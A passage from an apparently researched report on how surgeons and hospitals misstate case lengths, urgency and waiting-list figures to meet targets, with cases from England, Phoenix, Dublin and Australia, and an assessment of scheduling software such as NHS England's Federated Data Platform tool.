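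Those doctors knew the true range of lengths, so the experiment can't rule out that real surgeons overestimate their own speed. But optimism about speed should affect emergencies too, and emergency bookings in Olivares and colleagues' cardiac data were less often too short. Accuracy also varied by operation at one German university hospital, where surgeons booked too much time for a common vein operation, too little for a joint fracture operation and about the right amount for gallbladder removal.

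A hospital could test the two explanations by comparing the computer's prediction, the altered booking and the actual length of each operation, using data it mostly has already. If surgeons alter times because they know the patient, their changes should go in both directions and bring bookings closer to the actual length. If they are making room for another case, the cuts should cluster on days when the block is nearly full and often be just large enough to fit one more patient. Both motives probably exist in the same hospital, and sometimes in the same surgeon.

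### Misreporting between colleagues

Nurok, Lee and Ma (2015), in *Are surgeons and anesthesiologists lying to each other or gaming the system*, mailed questionnaires to 1,130 anesthesiologists and 1,130 surgeons across the United States. They asked how often the doctors had knowingly misreported facts to the other profession, such as blood loss, minor complications or the urgency of a case. Up to 27% of the anesthesiologists and 7% of the surgeons admitted doing so at least once a month. They did so mostly because of what a colleague might do with the truth, such as insist on unreasonable precautions, and less out of fear of blame.

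Only 252 doctors (11%) replied, so the surgeons' 7% is about nine people. Nurok and colleagues suspect the true figures are higher because few people like to admit deceiving colleagues. They could also be lower if doctors already worried about dishonesty were more likely to reply. The survey covered misreporting in general, so it does not show that surgeons falsify the lengths of their cases.

### Urgency, priority scores and unused blocks

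A surgeon can also get a patient into surgery sooner by classifying the case as more urgent. In Victoria, Australia, patients in urgency categories 1, 2 and 3 should have surgery within 30, 90 and 365 days, respectively. For *Attending to the micro in resource prioritisation*, McDougall, Feldman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 staff in a Melbourne hospital network. Some said clinicians avoided category 3 to make sure their patients got surgery at all. Category 2 then filled up, and some staff began informally dividing its patients into "2" and "2.5," which state policy advises against.

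The clinicians in this example seem to be acting for their patients, but other patients wait longer as a result. Under the state's rule, whoever has waited longest within a category goes first. A patient whose surgeon moved her up from the third category will therefore go ahead of a patient who truly needs surgery within 90 days but joined the list a day later. An honest surgeon's patients fall behind, which gives her a reason to copy her colleagues. Once every surgeon does this, nobody gains much, and the category becomes a less reliable guide to how urgently a patient needs surgery.

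The interviews can't show how common this is. Urgency is also a matter of judgment, so different labels for similar patients don't necessarily mean that anyone is cheating. Sandbaek and colleagues cite a survey in which decision-makers disagreed about how urgent the same conditions were.

Priority scores are harder to inflate unknowingly, because the clinician has to enter specific answers. New Zealand has the most evidence, and *Evaluation of tools used for waitlist prioritisation*, the Health New Zealand review discussed earlier, collects it. In a 2004 study, 13.5% of surgeons said that the financial threshold for surgery had a major influence on how they scored patients. Two other studies found surgeons who first decided whether to operate and then chose a score to match, giving distrust of the tool as one reason. A study of heart bypass patients found no inflation of the social part of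 the score.

In another study, researchers examined more than 5,000 scores by 16 general surgeons in Auckland to see whether scores rose between 1999 and 2002, after allowing for the complexity of the cases. Only half the surgeons showed a pattern that suggested gaming, and even that pattern may have arisen because family doctors learned which patients would pass the threshold and stopped referring the rest. New Zealand introduced a new tool for general surgery in 2018. *Development of the general surgery prioritization tool* (Srikumar, Eglinton and MacCormick, 2020) reports that most surgeons and others consulted supported it, but concerns about manipulation remained.

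Surgeons can also keep block time they don't expect to use. *ASCs’ block time hoarding problem*, a Becker's ASC article about outpatient surgery centers, attributes this to habit or self-protection. One administrator it quotes says that many surgeons don't monitor their blocks and often have half days. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from managers, who want the time back. A surgeon may instead be keeping a Thursday open for patients who usually turn up late in the week.

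The hospital's rules can encourage surgeons to hoard blocks. If the utilization formula counts released blocks against a surgeon, she gets the same score whether or not she releases a block she won't use, so she gains nothing by releasing it.

### Locks, feedback and penalties

The bluntest remedy is to lock the computer's prediction so that surgeons can't change it. This would stop them from shortening bookings, but it would also discard what they know, and it would do the most harm in unusual cases, where the prediction is worst. Surgeons might still get a shorter time by listing a simpler procedure. Locking predictions selectively seems better. A hospital could let surgeons keep changing times as long as their past changes had made bookings more accurate.

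Giving surgeons feedback takes fewer resources and is less insulting. The Texas campaign was a mild version of this, and its results are encouraging, although the study followed surgeons for only five months. University of Florida's *Optimizing operating room utilization through data driven culture change* describes a program in gynecologic surgery that gave surgeons anonymized data on everyone's performance and set up an online marketplace for unused blocks. It calls the release of the data the "most catalytic" phase, but the department made several changes together, including to how it prepared patients for anesthesia, so the effect of the data alone is unclear. Feedback also works best on surgeons who did not realize they were booking too little time. A surgeon who did it on purpose may only see confirmation that her colleagues do the same.

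Penalties seem more promising when surgeons deliberately understate how long a case will take. But if a hospital punishes only overruns, surgeons will ask for too much time and may avoid difficult patients. A fairer scheme penalizes errors in both directions. Suppose the hospital gives one penalty point for each idle minute and 1.75 for each overrun minute. By the newsvendor rule, the surgeon's expected penalty is then lowest when she asks for 133 minutes, which is the time the hospital wants her to book.

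| Time requested | Average charge per case |
|---|---|
| 133 min | 40.4 points |
| 127 min | 40.9 points |
| 110 min | 48.1 points |

In the second row, the surgeon asks for 127 minutes and loses only half a point more per case, or two points over the day, but she gets a fourth operation. The scheme therefore does little to deter small understatements, the kind that Dexter and colleagues found most often. A penalty large enough to deter them would also punish honest surgeons heavily for bad luck.

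### Paying for truthful reports

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as mechanism design, the search for rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. In *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, Conitzer and Vidali (2014) consider several machines that could do a job. Each machine's owner knows only how likely the machine is to finish within any given time, and may lie about this. The scheduler wants to minimize the total expected working time.

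The paper's first finding is that payments based only on reports fail to prevent misreporting. In its example, one machine has a 40% chance of finishing in its first period but reports 50%. The order of work stays the same, but the other machines now seem likely to spend less time on the job, so the first machine pays a smaller charge for their time. Similarly, if a hospital charged a surgeon for the delay implied by her own estimate, she could reduce the charge by stating a shorter operation length.

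Conitzer and Vidali solve this by basing payments on what actually happens. In the simplest version, each machine's owner pays for the time the other machines actually spent. Each owner then bears the cost of all the work, including their own machine's, and does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do too. In a more elaborate version, owners never have to pay, and the owner of a machine that fails to finish receives nothing.

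Surgery doesn't fit the model well. The model's scheduler can stop one machine and hand its job to another, but a hospital can't do that halfway through an operation. The elaborate version also assumes that the longer a machine has worked, the less likely it is to finish in the next period, whereas an operation usually becomes more likely to finish as the surgeon nears the end.

In the ten-hour block, the fourth patient adds an average of about 27 minutes of overtime. If the hospital charged the surgeon for that overtime at $60 a minute, one of the values Caserta and colleagues use, she would owe about $1,600 on average. The charge would not depend on her stated case length, so she would have no reason to misstate it, and she would add the patient only if the case was worth that much to her. But that could keep out a patient who should have had surgery, because most of the benefit goes to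 the patient and the hospital. The hospital would have to credit the surgeon for that benefit too, so someone would again have to decide what a shorter wait is worth. Many surgeons would also object, with some reason, to paying for overtime caused by an unexpected bleed.

### Retraining on altered records

Altered bookings can also make the next version of the software less accurate. A model trained to predict booked times will reproduce any understatement in them. Suppose surgeons cut every prediction by a twelfth, so they book 110 minutes for a 120-minute case. The retrained model predicts 110. If the surgeons make the same cut again, they book 101, and the next model predicts 101, although the operation still takes 120. In Texas, surgeons and booking staff altered only a fifth of the predictions, so the bookings would drift much more slowly, but each round would still move them further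 from the actual operating times.

Training on actual lengths avoids this, because the record of when a patient enters and leaves the room doesn't depend on what the surgeon requested. Altered bookings can still affect predictions if the model uses the requested time as an input. A model that is given both numbers may learn that a case booked for 110 minutes usually takes 120, and add the difference back. This works while surgeons' habits stay the same. If the hospital persuades them to be honest, the model will predict 131 minutes for a truthful request of 120 until it has learned from enough new cases. If surgeons notice that the software always adds 9%, they may ask for less.

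Unlike booked operating times, urgency categories and priority scores cannot be checked against a recorded result. When a surgeon lists a patient as needing surgery within 90 days, nobody later records how long the patient could safely have waited. A model trained to assign urgency from past labels will learn any inflation in them, and it will still score well when developers test it against labels inflated in the same way.

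## How hospitals adjust waiting lists and records to meet targets

Hospitals have a conflict of interest much like their surgeons'. They measure their own waiting times and report them to governments and funders, who use the figures to judge the hospitals. A manager who can't find more operating time can still improve the figures by changing which patients count as waiting or the date their wait starts.

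### Meeting a target without treating anyone sooner

England's usual target is for 92% of the people on its waiting list for planned care to have waited less than 18 weeks. For 2025/26, it set an easier goal of at least 65%. Suppose a specialty has to reach 65% and has 100 people waiting, 60 of them for less than 18 weeks.

| What the hospital does | People on the list | Waiting less than 18 weeks | Score |
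|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Treats eight people who have waited longer than 18 weeks | 92 | 60 | 65.2% |
| Removes the same eight people untreated | 92 | 60 | 65.2% |
| Restarts the clock for five of them | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Treats eight urgent patients who joined last month | 92 | 52 | 56.5% |

A hospital gets the same score whether it treats eight long-waiting patients or deletes them from the list. It can reach that score by restarting the clock for fewer than eight, because someone who has waited a year then counts as a new arrival. Treating eight urgent new patients lowers the score, although it may be the best use of the operating time.

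A hospital can also suspend patients from the waiting list, which temporarily removes them from the count. If the target is a maximum wait, the hospital can operate on someone about to exceed the limit before a sicker patient who joined later. Or staff can record a time that meets the target instead of the actual time.

Most of these steps have honest uses. Some people on a waiting list die, move away, have surgery privately or get better, and a patient with pneumonia can't have her knee replaced this month. An outsider who sees only the totals can't tell whether a removal was honest.

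### England's adjusted lists

In 2001, the government was judging England's hospitals by the length of their waiting lists and by an 18-month maximum wait. According to the National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (2001), about 1,007,000 people were waiting for admission that March. Hospitals had suspended another 77,000 for medical or personal reasons, and the published list had never included such patients. The National Audit Office still thought the list probably overstated the number of people waiting, because many hospitals had failed to remove people who had died, moved or no longer wanted treatment.

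Auditors surveyed 558 consultants in three specialties, and almost 300 said they would treat patients out of clinical order to help meet targets, according to Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* (2001). A fifth of those surveyed said they had frequently done so in 1999–2000 to shorten the list or avoid breaching the 18-month limit. HSJ reported one of the auditors' examples, in which surgeons reversed routine vasectomies while patients with bladder tumors waited.

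A second investigation that year found that nine NHS trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals, had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an incorrect procedure, and in others someone appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately. At St Bartholomew's and The London, the adjustments went on from 1996 to November 2000, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament.

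The National Audit Office, in *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists*, asked the health department to look more closely at any trust that had suspended more than 10% of its patients and had more than 2% waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both criteria. The test is sensible because trusts with long waits have a reason to adjust their lists and can do so by suspending patients, but it would miss a trust that had already hidden its long waiters. The auditors also wanted trusts to stop using confidentiality clauses when staff left and to be required to give each other full employment histories.

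From 2001, the government gave each trust a star rating based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror." They argued that it could work only if the measured part of a hospital's work fairly represented the rest and few managers gamed the figures.

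In 2002, inspectors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Some of the worst harm involved no false records. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

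### Veterans missing from the list in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had a waiting-list scandal in 2014. Its goal was to see patients within 14 days. The VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that new patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment. The VA's inspector general found in an interim report that May that a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days. About 1,700 others were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list.

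A clerk could hide a veteran's wait with a few extra clicks. The clerk found the next open appointment, asked whether the veteran would accept it, and then entered that date as the one the veteran had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero days. Waiting times were among the results that counted toward managers' awards and raises.

News reports had linked the delays to about 40 deaths. The inspectors confirmed the false waiting times and the missing names. In their final report that August, they also identified 28 patients who had clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but they could not conclusively say that the delays had caused the deaths.

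The 1,700 veterans missing from the waiting list were harder for auditors to detect than the adjusted English records. Auditors can find patients who were removed from a list by comparing it with an earlier version, but this doesn't reveal patients who were never added.

### Whether targets shortened real waits

Some evidence from England suggests that targets can shorten actual waits as well as change the records. By the end of March 2003, English trusts reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, reported 10%, 16% and 22% of patients waiting that long, and their figures had generally not improved. Bevan and Hood treat this as a natural experiment, but they warn that nobody systematically audited the English figures, so they could not say how much of the improvement was genuine.

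The known manipulation seems too small to explain the shorter waits. In March 2001, 42,000 people in England had waited more than a year. Even if each of the nearly 6,000 adjusted records had hidden another such wait, the total would have been only about a seventh higher. Undiscovered cases could raise that share, and extra government money also helped shorten waits.

Patient surveys provide an independent check on the waiting times reported for emergency departments. In 2004/05, trusts reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The official figure looks badly inflated, but the surveys also indicate that the service had improved, since the patients' figure was 69% two years earlier.

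Targets also improved when the government measured more of the wait. The 2003 figures counted the wait only from when a specialist put the patient on the list for admission, which left out the months before. A later measure started at the referral. By that measure, 306,034 people had been waiting more than a year in January 2008, according to *The NAO report on NHS waiting times for elective care in England* (Findlay, 2014). Six years later, only a few hundred had been waiting that long, and the share waiting more than 18 weeks had fallen from 39% to 6%.

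Auditors were still finding mistakes in 2014. Clinical Services Journal's *Waiting time data 'unreliable', says NAO* reports that in 167 of the cases they sampled, the trust had made at least one error in recording the wait. But some errors made waits look longer and others shorter, so it is hard to see how they could have produced a drop of 300,000. The targets probably got many people treated sooner, with some harm to patients whose care nobody was measuring.

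### Convenient times and cameras

Falsified response times can leave a visible pattern. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Normally, a graph of the number of calls by response time declines gradually and unevenly after eight minutes. At some services, the graph had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified slightly late arrivals as on time. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

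A hospital could run the same test on its operating rooms. Many hospitals track whether the first case of the day starts on time, and the time is usually entered by a nurse who is busy with the patient. If the target allows a five-minute delay, many recorded starts at exactly five minutes and hardly any at six would be suspicious. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test, so nobody knows how common falsified start times are.

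Ordinary inaccuracy is better documented. *Computer Vision Fixes Operating Room Clock Delays* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study at Stanford Health Care in which cameras and image-recognition software recorded when patients entered and left 15 operating rooms over eight months. The software was as accurate as people who reviewed the video without seeing the software's results. The nurses' entries were five to six minutes late, and the delay grew during long transplant operations and on late shifts.

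These errors look unintentional. A late entry makes a punctual start seem late, which a team trying to meet a target would not want, and tiredness explains why the delay grew at night. But the errors can still affect software that learns from the records. The recorded length of a case is right if staff enter both the arrival and the departure five minutes late, but if they enter only the departure late, the case seems five minutes longer, and a model trained on such records would add 20 minutes to a day with four cases.

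Cameras make it much harder to write down 8:00 for a patient who came in at 8:09. But the hospital still has to decide which event counts as the start. If it chooses the patient's arrival in the room, the team can wheel her in at 8:00 and leave her on the table until the surgeon appears at 8:25, and the camera would correctly record a punctual start. If an emergency upstairs delayed the surgeon, the record would include that only if someone entered it. Staff may also object to being filmed all day, particularly if managers use the footage to judge individuals. Operating room cameras also can't record anything about patients who are still waiting for surgery.

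### Weekend clinics at Children's Health Ireland

A recent dispute at Children's Health Ireland (CHI), which runs Dublin's public children's hospitals, concerned which children on a waiting list were seen and what happened to them afterwards. Ireland's National Treatment Purchase Fund pays for extra care for people on long public waiting lists, including clinics that hospital staff run outside normal hours. In late 2021, two senior examiners appointed by CHI reviewed one clinical department and raised concerns about Saturday clinics that the fund had paid for. CHI never published their report, but newspapers and broadcasters obtained it in 2025.

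RTÉ News' *Unpublished CHI report calls for review of use of NTPF* gives the main points about access. The Irish Times' *HSE was aware of report on allegations of toxic culture* adds the amount paid to the consultant who ran the clinics. Children's Health Ireland (CHI) replied in a statement and then in its *Summary of findings, recommendations and updates* (2025).

| Issue | The internal report | The hospital's reply |
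|---|---|---|
| Choice of patients | The clinics did not see the children who had waited longest | The place first planned for the clinic lacked some diagnostic services, and this determined which children could come |
| Need for the clinics | Staff could have seen these children during normal working hours | The work was additional to the consultant's contracted hours |
| Children needing surgery | 45 went back on one consultant's long list, though others could have operated sooner | CHI reviewed the list and shared patients among the department's surgeons by September 2022 |
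| Money | The consultant received an extra €35,800 | The fund paid the hospital and made no direct payments to staff |

The two accounts of the money are compatible, since CHI says it pays staff itself for additional work. The reply about the choice of patients is also plausible, but it explains only why the clinic broke the rule that patients who have waited longest come first. It does not show that the clinic was a good use of the fund's money.

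The examiners also questioned the speed of the clinics. Each child got ten minutes, and the consultant, working alone, saw up to 48 in a day. The consultant's weekday clinic had a limit of 23, with at least one junior doctor helping. The fee was €200 per child, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

After their clinic visits, the 45 children moved from the outpatient waiting list to the surgical one. A fund that pays for consultations can count this as a success even if no child has surgery any sooner.

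The examiners wrote that the decision about the 45 "appears not to be in the best interest of the child" and that each case needed further examination. This is a serious concern from people who had studied the documents, but it does not establish that anyone acted dishonestly or that a child was harmed. CHI did not inform the families. It said there was no significant scientific evidence that delay would harm these patients. Even if that is right, parents might have wanted to know that another surgeon had a shorter list.

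The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, referred the report to the police. The fund suspended its out-of-hours work with CHI, which had averaged four operations and 115 outpatient consultations a week. It also asked all public hospitals it paid for such work to confirm that they were following the rules, and said it would consider recovering any misused money.

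In June 2026 the HSE published its chief internal auditor's audit of CHI, *Review of Governance and Equity in Patient Access and Waiting List Management* (2026). It covered orthopedics, urology and respiratory medicine from January 2023 to May 2025, so it did not re-examine what happened in 2021. The auditors found no clear evidence of unequal access. They attributed delays mainly to shortages of staff and capacity, including space, and found that records were often incomplete or inconsistent. They also found weak oversight of the extra work that the fund and the HSE paid for.

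The poor records would have made unequal access difficult to detect, which weakens the first of those conclusions. KFM Radio's *CHI audit recommends stronger waiting list governance* notes that the auditors also had a limited sample. A separate review of families' experiences found that in October 2025, 67% of children with urgent referrals on the lists for admission had waited longer than the 28-day target. CHI says average waits for inpatient and day-case treatment have fallen from 8.9 months to 6.9 over the past year.

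Children can also disappear from a waiting list without anyone gaming a target. The Kildare Nationalist's *1,700 children left waiting over four weeks for 'urgent' appointments* reports that an earlier internal audit at CHI found appointments that the hospital had cancelled and never rescheduled because it lacked capacity, including 77 for urgent patients. The Irish Examiner's *Staff shortages and lack of space behind long waits at children's hospitals* reports that nine-year-old Harvey Morrison Sherratt died in July 2025 after the hospital had taken him off a surgery list without his family's knowledge. The newspaper does not say that the removal caused his death.

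### England's dispute over removals

England has argued since 2025 about how much of the recent fall in its waiting list is real. The list counts pathways, each of which runs from a referral to the start of treatment, so one person can appear more than once. The argument is about pathways that leave the list without any report that they are complete. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) calculates them as

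unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

In 2025/26, hospitals removed 21.8 million pathways and reported 18.6 million of them as completed, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). The remaining 3.18 million, about 15%, were unreported removals.

Watson and Fisher (2025) pointed out in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025, yet the list shrank. They found about 245,000 unreported removals a month over two years, whereas the whole list fell by only 29,814 between April and May 2025.

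The government was also paying hospitals to check their lists, a process called validation. Hospitals received £33 for each pathway closed above an agreed baseline, according to *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), which the opposition's health spokesman sent to the statistics regulator. Payments for the year came to £32.5 million, enough for about 986,000 closures at that rate. But the health department told Parliament it did not centrally hold the number of pathways removed through validation. Official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and the patient should get a letter. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

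NHS England has a reasonable defense of unreported removals. They made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14% since 2021, so they are neither new nor unusually common. Many occur because a hospital recorded a completed treatment too late for the monthly deadline. At least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or hospital care, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

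That care may have been only a first consultation, though, so the 73% doesn't show how many patients got the treatment they needed. Hospitals gave a usable reason for only 113,000 unreported removals, or about 4% of a year's total. Among those, 49% of patients had started treatment.

Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributed 17% of the list's change in direction to extra unreported removals and 83% to more care. It also calculated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 without the extra removals, which means they account for two-thirds of the fall. The figures differ because the list had been growing, and most of the additional care went into stopping that growth. The analysis therefore supports both a minister who says hospitals are treating more people and a critic who says most of the drop in the total came from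 removals.

England reached its 65% goal for the 18-week target in 2025/26, but according to HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, experts attributed most of the improvement in the final month to a record number of unreported removals from the waiting list. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees official figures, concluded in July that the published data did not clearly separate patients who had been treated from those removed without treatment. The data also did not show how many people later went back on the list. This does not prove that hospitals removed patients improperly, but they could have done so without the national figures showing it.

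### Scheduling from an incomplete list

An automated scheduler works from the list it receives. Suppose three patients have waited 10, 20 and 60 weeks, and the software tries to reduce their average wait, which is 30 weeks. If a clerk removes the third patient by mistake, the average drops to 15 weeks even though no one has had surgery, and the software divides the available dates between the other two. If the clerk instead resets her waiting time to zero, she stays on the list but moves from first place to last under any rule that favors long waits.

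A specialty can also lose operating time when its patients are missing from the list. Under the formula that Báez and colleagues used in Santiago, a specialty whose patients need 400 of the 1,000 hours of surgery on the list gets 40% of the hospital's 195 weekly operating hours, or 78. If patients who need 50 of those 400 hours disappear from the list, the specialty gets 350/950 of the weekly hours, or about 72. When the patients return, the specialty has about six fewer hours a week to treat them until someone recalculates the shares.

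A better objective function would not help patients who are missing from the data, because its weights on waiting and fairness apply only to patients who are recorded. A hospital could even score better on a check for unequal waits between racial groups if it lost track of the patients who were hardest to reach. In Dublin, software that scheduled one consultant's list could have found the best available dates for the 45 children on it, but not an earlier date with a colleague.

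When a hospital can't immediately book a patient through England's electronic referral system, the patient goes onto a separate list. Watson and Fisher report that the system automatically removes patients from this list after 180 days without action. Hospitals are supposed to include these referrals in their official figures but don't always. Some of these patients may therefore never have appeared on the waiting list that a scheduler would use.

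A hospital can reduce the risk by storing the original referral date where nobody can overwrite it, and by keeping removed patients in the data with the reason for their removal. It can then check how many of these patients return with a new referral or arrive as emergencies. If many of the patients marked "no longer needs surgery" have surgery within a year, the hospital should stop trusting that label and contact the other patients who received it.

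## Who sets the priorities in scheduling software today

Dozens of English hospitals use the same software to remove patients from the surgery waiting list and schedule the rest into operating rooms. The tool, called the Inpatients Care Co-ordination Solution, is part of the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which the US company Palantir built to combine data from separate hospital systems. NHS England has published a good deal about the tool's results but much less about how it ranks patients.

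### How England's tool suggests patients

NHS England's *Inpatients CCS* describes a tool that makes rule-based suggestions for operating sessions up to 12 weeks ahead. The tool also supports the "6-4-2" routine, in which hospital staff review sessions six, four and two weeks beforehand. A government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament describes an earlier version, which went live in Newcastle in March 2023. It counts the unbooked minutes in a session and suggests patients to fill them, based on priority. Clinicians can change a patient's priority, and booking staff can presumably ignore the software's suggestions.

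"Based on their priority" could mean several things. Suppose a session has 70 unbooked minutes. Ann is the most urgent patient, but she needs 120 minutes. Ben is less urgent, needs 65 minutes and has waited ten weeks. Carol is the least urgent, needs 45 minutes and has waited a year. A rule that picks the most urgent patient who fits would suggest Ben, and a rule that favors long waits would suggest Carol. To treat Ann, staff would have to rearrange the session or find another one. NHS England calls the tool's suggestions transparent, but its description doesn't state the rules, any weights, or who chose the rules.

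NHS England does publish what it measures, which gives some idea of its priorities. *Measuring the impact* explains that, for this tool, NHS England automatically collects data on utilization and additional patients treated. A hospital that knows its results will appear in those figures has a reason to schedule Ben or Carol rather than leave a gap, and to choose two short cases over one long one.

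The same software flags waiting list entries that may no longer be needed, using what NHS England calls an agreed set of criteria. By the end of March 2026, users had requested the removal of 87,842 patients, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). NHS England describes these removals as "safely" requested. But its *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* explains that the total counts every request, so it would include any that a clinician later rejected or that turned out to be a mistake.

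### 111,589 additional patients

NHS England reports that hospitals using the tool had treated 111,589 additional patients in their operating rooms by the end of March 2026. For each trust, it calculates

additional patients = cases since adoption − (average weekly cases before adoption × weeks since adoption)

and then adds up the results. Suppose a trust did 200 cases a week before it adopted the tool and has done 210 a week since. After one year, the formula gives 520 additional patients, and after two years 1,040, although the weekly improvement hasn't changed. The national total can therefore keep growing even if the tool has stopped making any difference.

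The formula also includes gains that had other causes. If the trust did ten more cases a week because it hired two anesthesiologists, those cases would still be counted as the tool's effect. NHS England acknowledges that it has not controlled for other variables and can't draw conclusions about cause and effect. Yet in the same explanation it makes a causal claim, that the figure shows how the product is "helping trusts treat more patients."

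In June 2026 the campaign group Foxglove obtained figures for individual trusts through a freedom of information request. Foxglove's *Our investigation shows a third of NHS trusts using Palantir’s FDP tools* (2026) reports that 13 of 41 trusts did fewer operations after adopting the tool, 9,073 fewer between them. NHS England had counted 39 trusts as "realising benefits" from the part of the tool that schedules operating rooms. Unless the two lists of trusts differ a lot, some of the trusts NHS England counted as benefiting did fewer operations.

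Foxglove argues that if Palantir takes credit for the increases, it has to accept blame for the decreases. That is a fair reply to the publicity, but the decreases are no better evidence of the tool's effect than the increases. A trust may have done fewer operations because it closed a room for repairs or took on longer cases. Taking on longer cases could even be an improvement, since a six-hour cancer operation and a 20-minute cataract operation each count as one patient. Foxglove has a stronger complaint that NHS England hasn't published the same figures for trusts that don't use the tool. If those trusts also increased their operations by 5%, a 5% increase among users would be very weak evidence that the tool helped.

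Reports from individual hospitals have similar problems:

| Hospital | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster | Bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months |
| Coventry and Warwickshire (UHCW) | 10% improvement in the share of sessions scheduled, 25% more cases scheduled |
| Chesterfield Royal | 232 more patients in nine months (3.7%), 5% more sessions scheduled |

The Chelsea and Westminster figures come from the hospital's own evaluation. Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* quotes a clinician who saw "critical blind spots and confounding factors" in it. Waddell's *Sold on data*, a student report from the University of Edinburgh, describes a later analysis by the BMJ, a medical journal. The BMJ used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and checks whether the later results depart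 from it. This is a stronger test than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a waiting list that was already shrinking would probably have kept shrinking without the tool. According to Waddell, the BMJ found inconsistencies in the pilot data and concluded that the hospital's celebrated 28% cut in its waiting list could not be credited to the tool.

NHS England's *More patients going through surgery in Coventry and Warwickshire* and *Chesterfield Royal Hospital drives theatre efficiency with help from new digital tool* report the results for the other two hospitals. Chesterfield's chief digital officer attributes the gain to getting more cases done per list. But if the hospital's figures for patients and sessions cover the same period, patients rose by a smaller percentage than sessions did, and patients per session fell by about 1%. The extra patients would then have come from running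 more sessions, which also takes more staff time.

Chesterfield also reports a benefit for staff. Before the change, 78% of its ear, nose and throat lists overran, by an average of 56 minutes. Far fewer do now. This result deserves more attention than the patient count because it suggests that software promoted for filling operating rooms can also help staff go home on time.

Imperial Consultants' *FDP Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out an evaluation that may provide better evidence, beginning with this tool and another for discharging patients. It combines statistical estimates of their effects with research on unintended consequences, national surveys and an assessment of value for money. Politicians may decide the tool's future before that evidence arrives. Novara Media's *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (2026) reported in July that MPs had called on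 the government to use a break clause in Palantir's contract and find a British provider. A new supplier would not necessarily change whose surgery comes first, because hospitals could ask it to write the same rules.

### Mayo Clinic, Seoul and Winnipeg

Three other hospitals have systems at different stages. *Opmed and Mayo Clinic Unveil Multimodal AI Platform at ACC.26* (Pennic, 2026) reports on an announcement by Opmed, which sells scheduling software. *새벽 3시 AI가 깨우는 삼성서울병원…데이터로 진료·수술 지연 '최소화'* (임, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes an in-house system in Seoul. *Could AI help reduce surgical backlog?* (Karpa, 2026) covers a Canadian trial.

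| | Mayo Clinic and Opmed | Samsung Medical Center, Seoul | Health Sciences Centre, Winnipeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Predicts the length of heart and blood vessel procedures | Forecasts the day's demand and simulates the use of beds, ORs, equipment and staff | Predicts demand for surgery and helps plan OR schedules |
| Stated aim | Less idle time and overtime | Shorter waits from consultation to surgery | More operations and shorter waits |
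| Who developed it | Opmed, in a joint study with the hospital | The hospital | A team led by an orthopedic surgeon |
| Results so far | Average error cut from 1.13 hours to 0.56 | The hospital says it is relieving bottlenecks | None yet from Winnipeg |

None of the three appears to have published weights for overtime, idle time or waiting.

Opmed's result concerns forecast accuracy, and a hospital still has to decide how many minutes to book. The announcement gives two costs for an unused OR, $50 to $150 a minute and roughly $1,000 an hour (about $17 a minute), which would lead to very different decisions. If an overrun minute costs $60, one of the values Caserta and colleagues use, the newsvendor rule can be applied to the earlier case with a median length of 120 minutes. It gives a booking of 152 minutes if idle time costs $1,000 an hour and 101 minutes if it costs $150 a minute. If a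 company set either number as the default and the hospital never changed it, the company would have decided how often the nurses stay late.

The choice of value also changes how much the software seems to be worth. Opmed says it can recover more than 200 hours per room each year, or about 48 minutes per working day. Two hundred hours would be worth $200,000 at the lower value and between $600,000 and $1.8 million at the higher ones.

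In Seoul, the software updates its forecasts at 3 a.m. each day, and staff see them when they arrive. If the simulation predicts a crowd at the blood-drawing room or the CT scanner, the hospital can move people and space there in advance. Staff still choose whose wait to shorten. The hospital describes the change as a move from its staff's unwritten knowledge to data. That should make its decisions easier to examine. But some of the staff's knowledge may have been about fairness, such as which ward always gives up a nurse when another is short, and data on past demand wouldn't include it.

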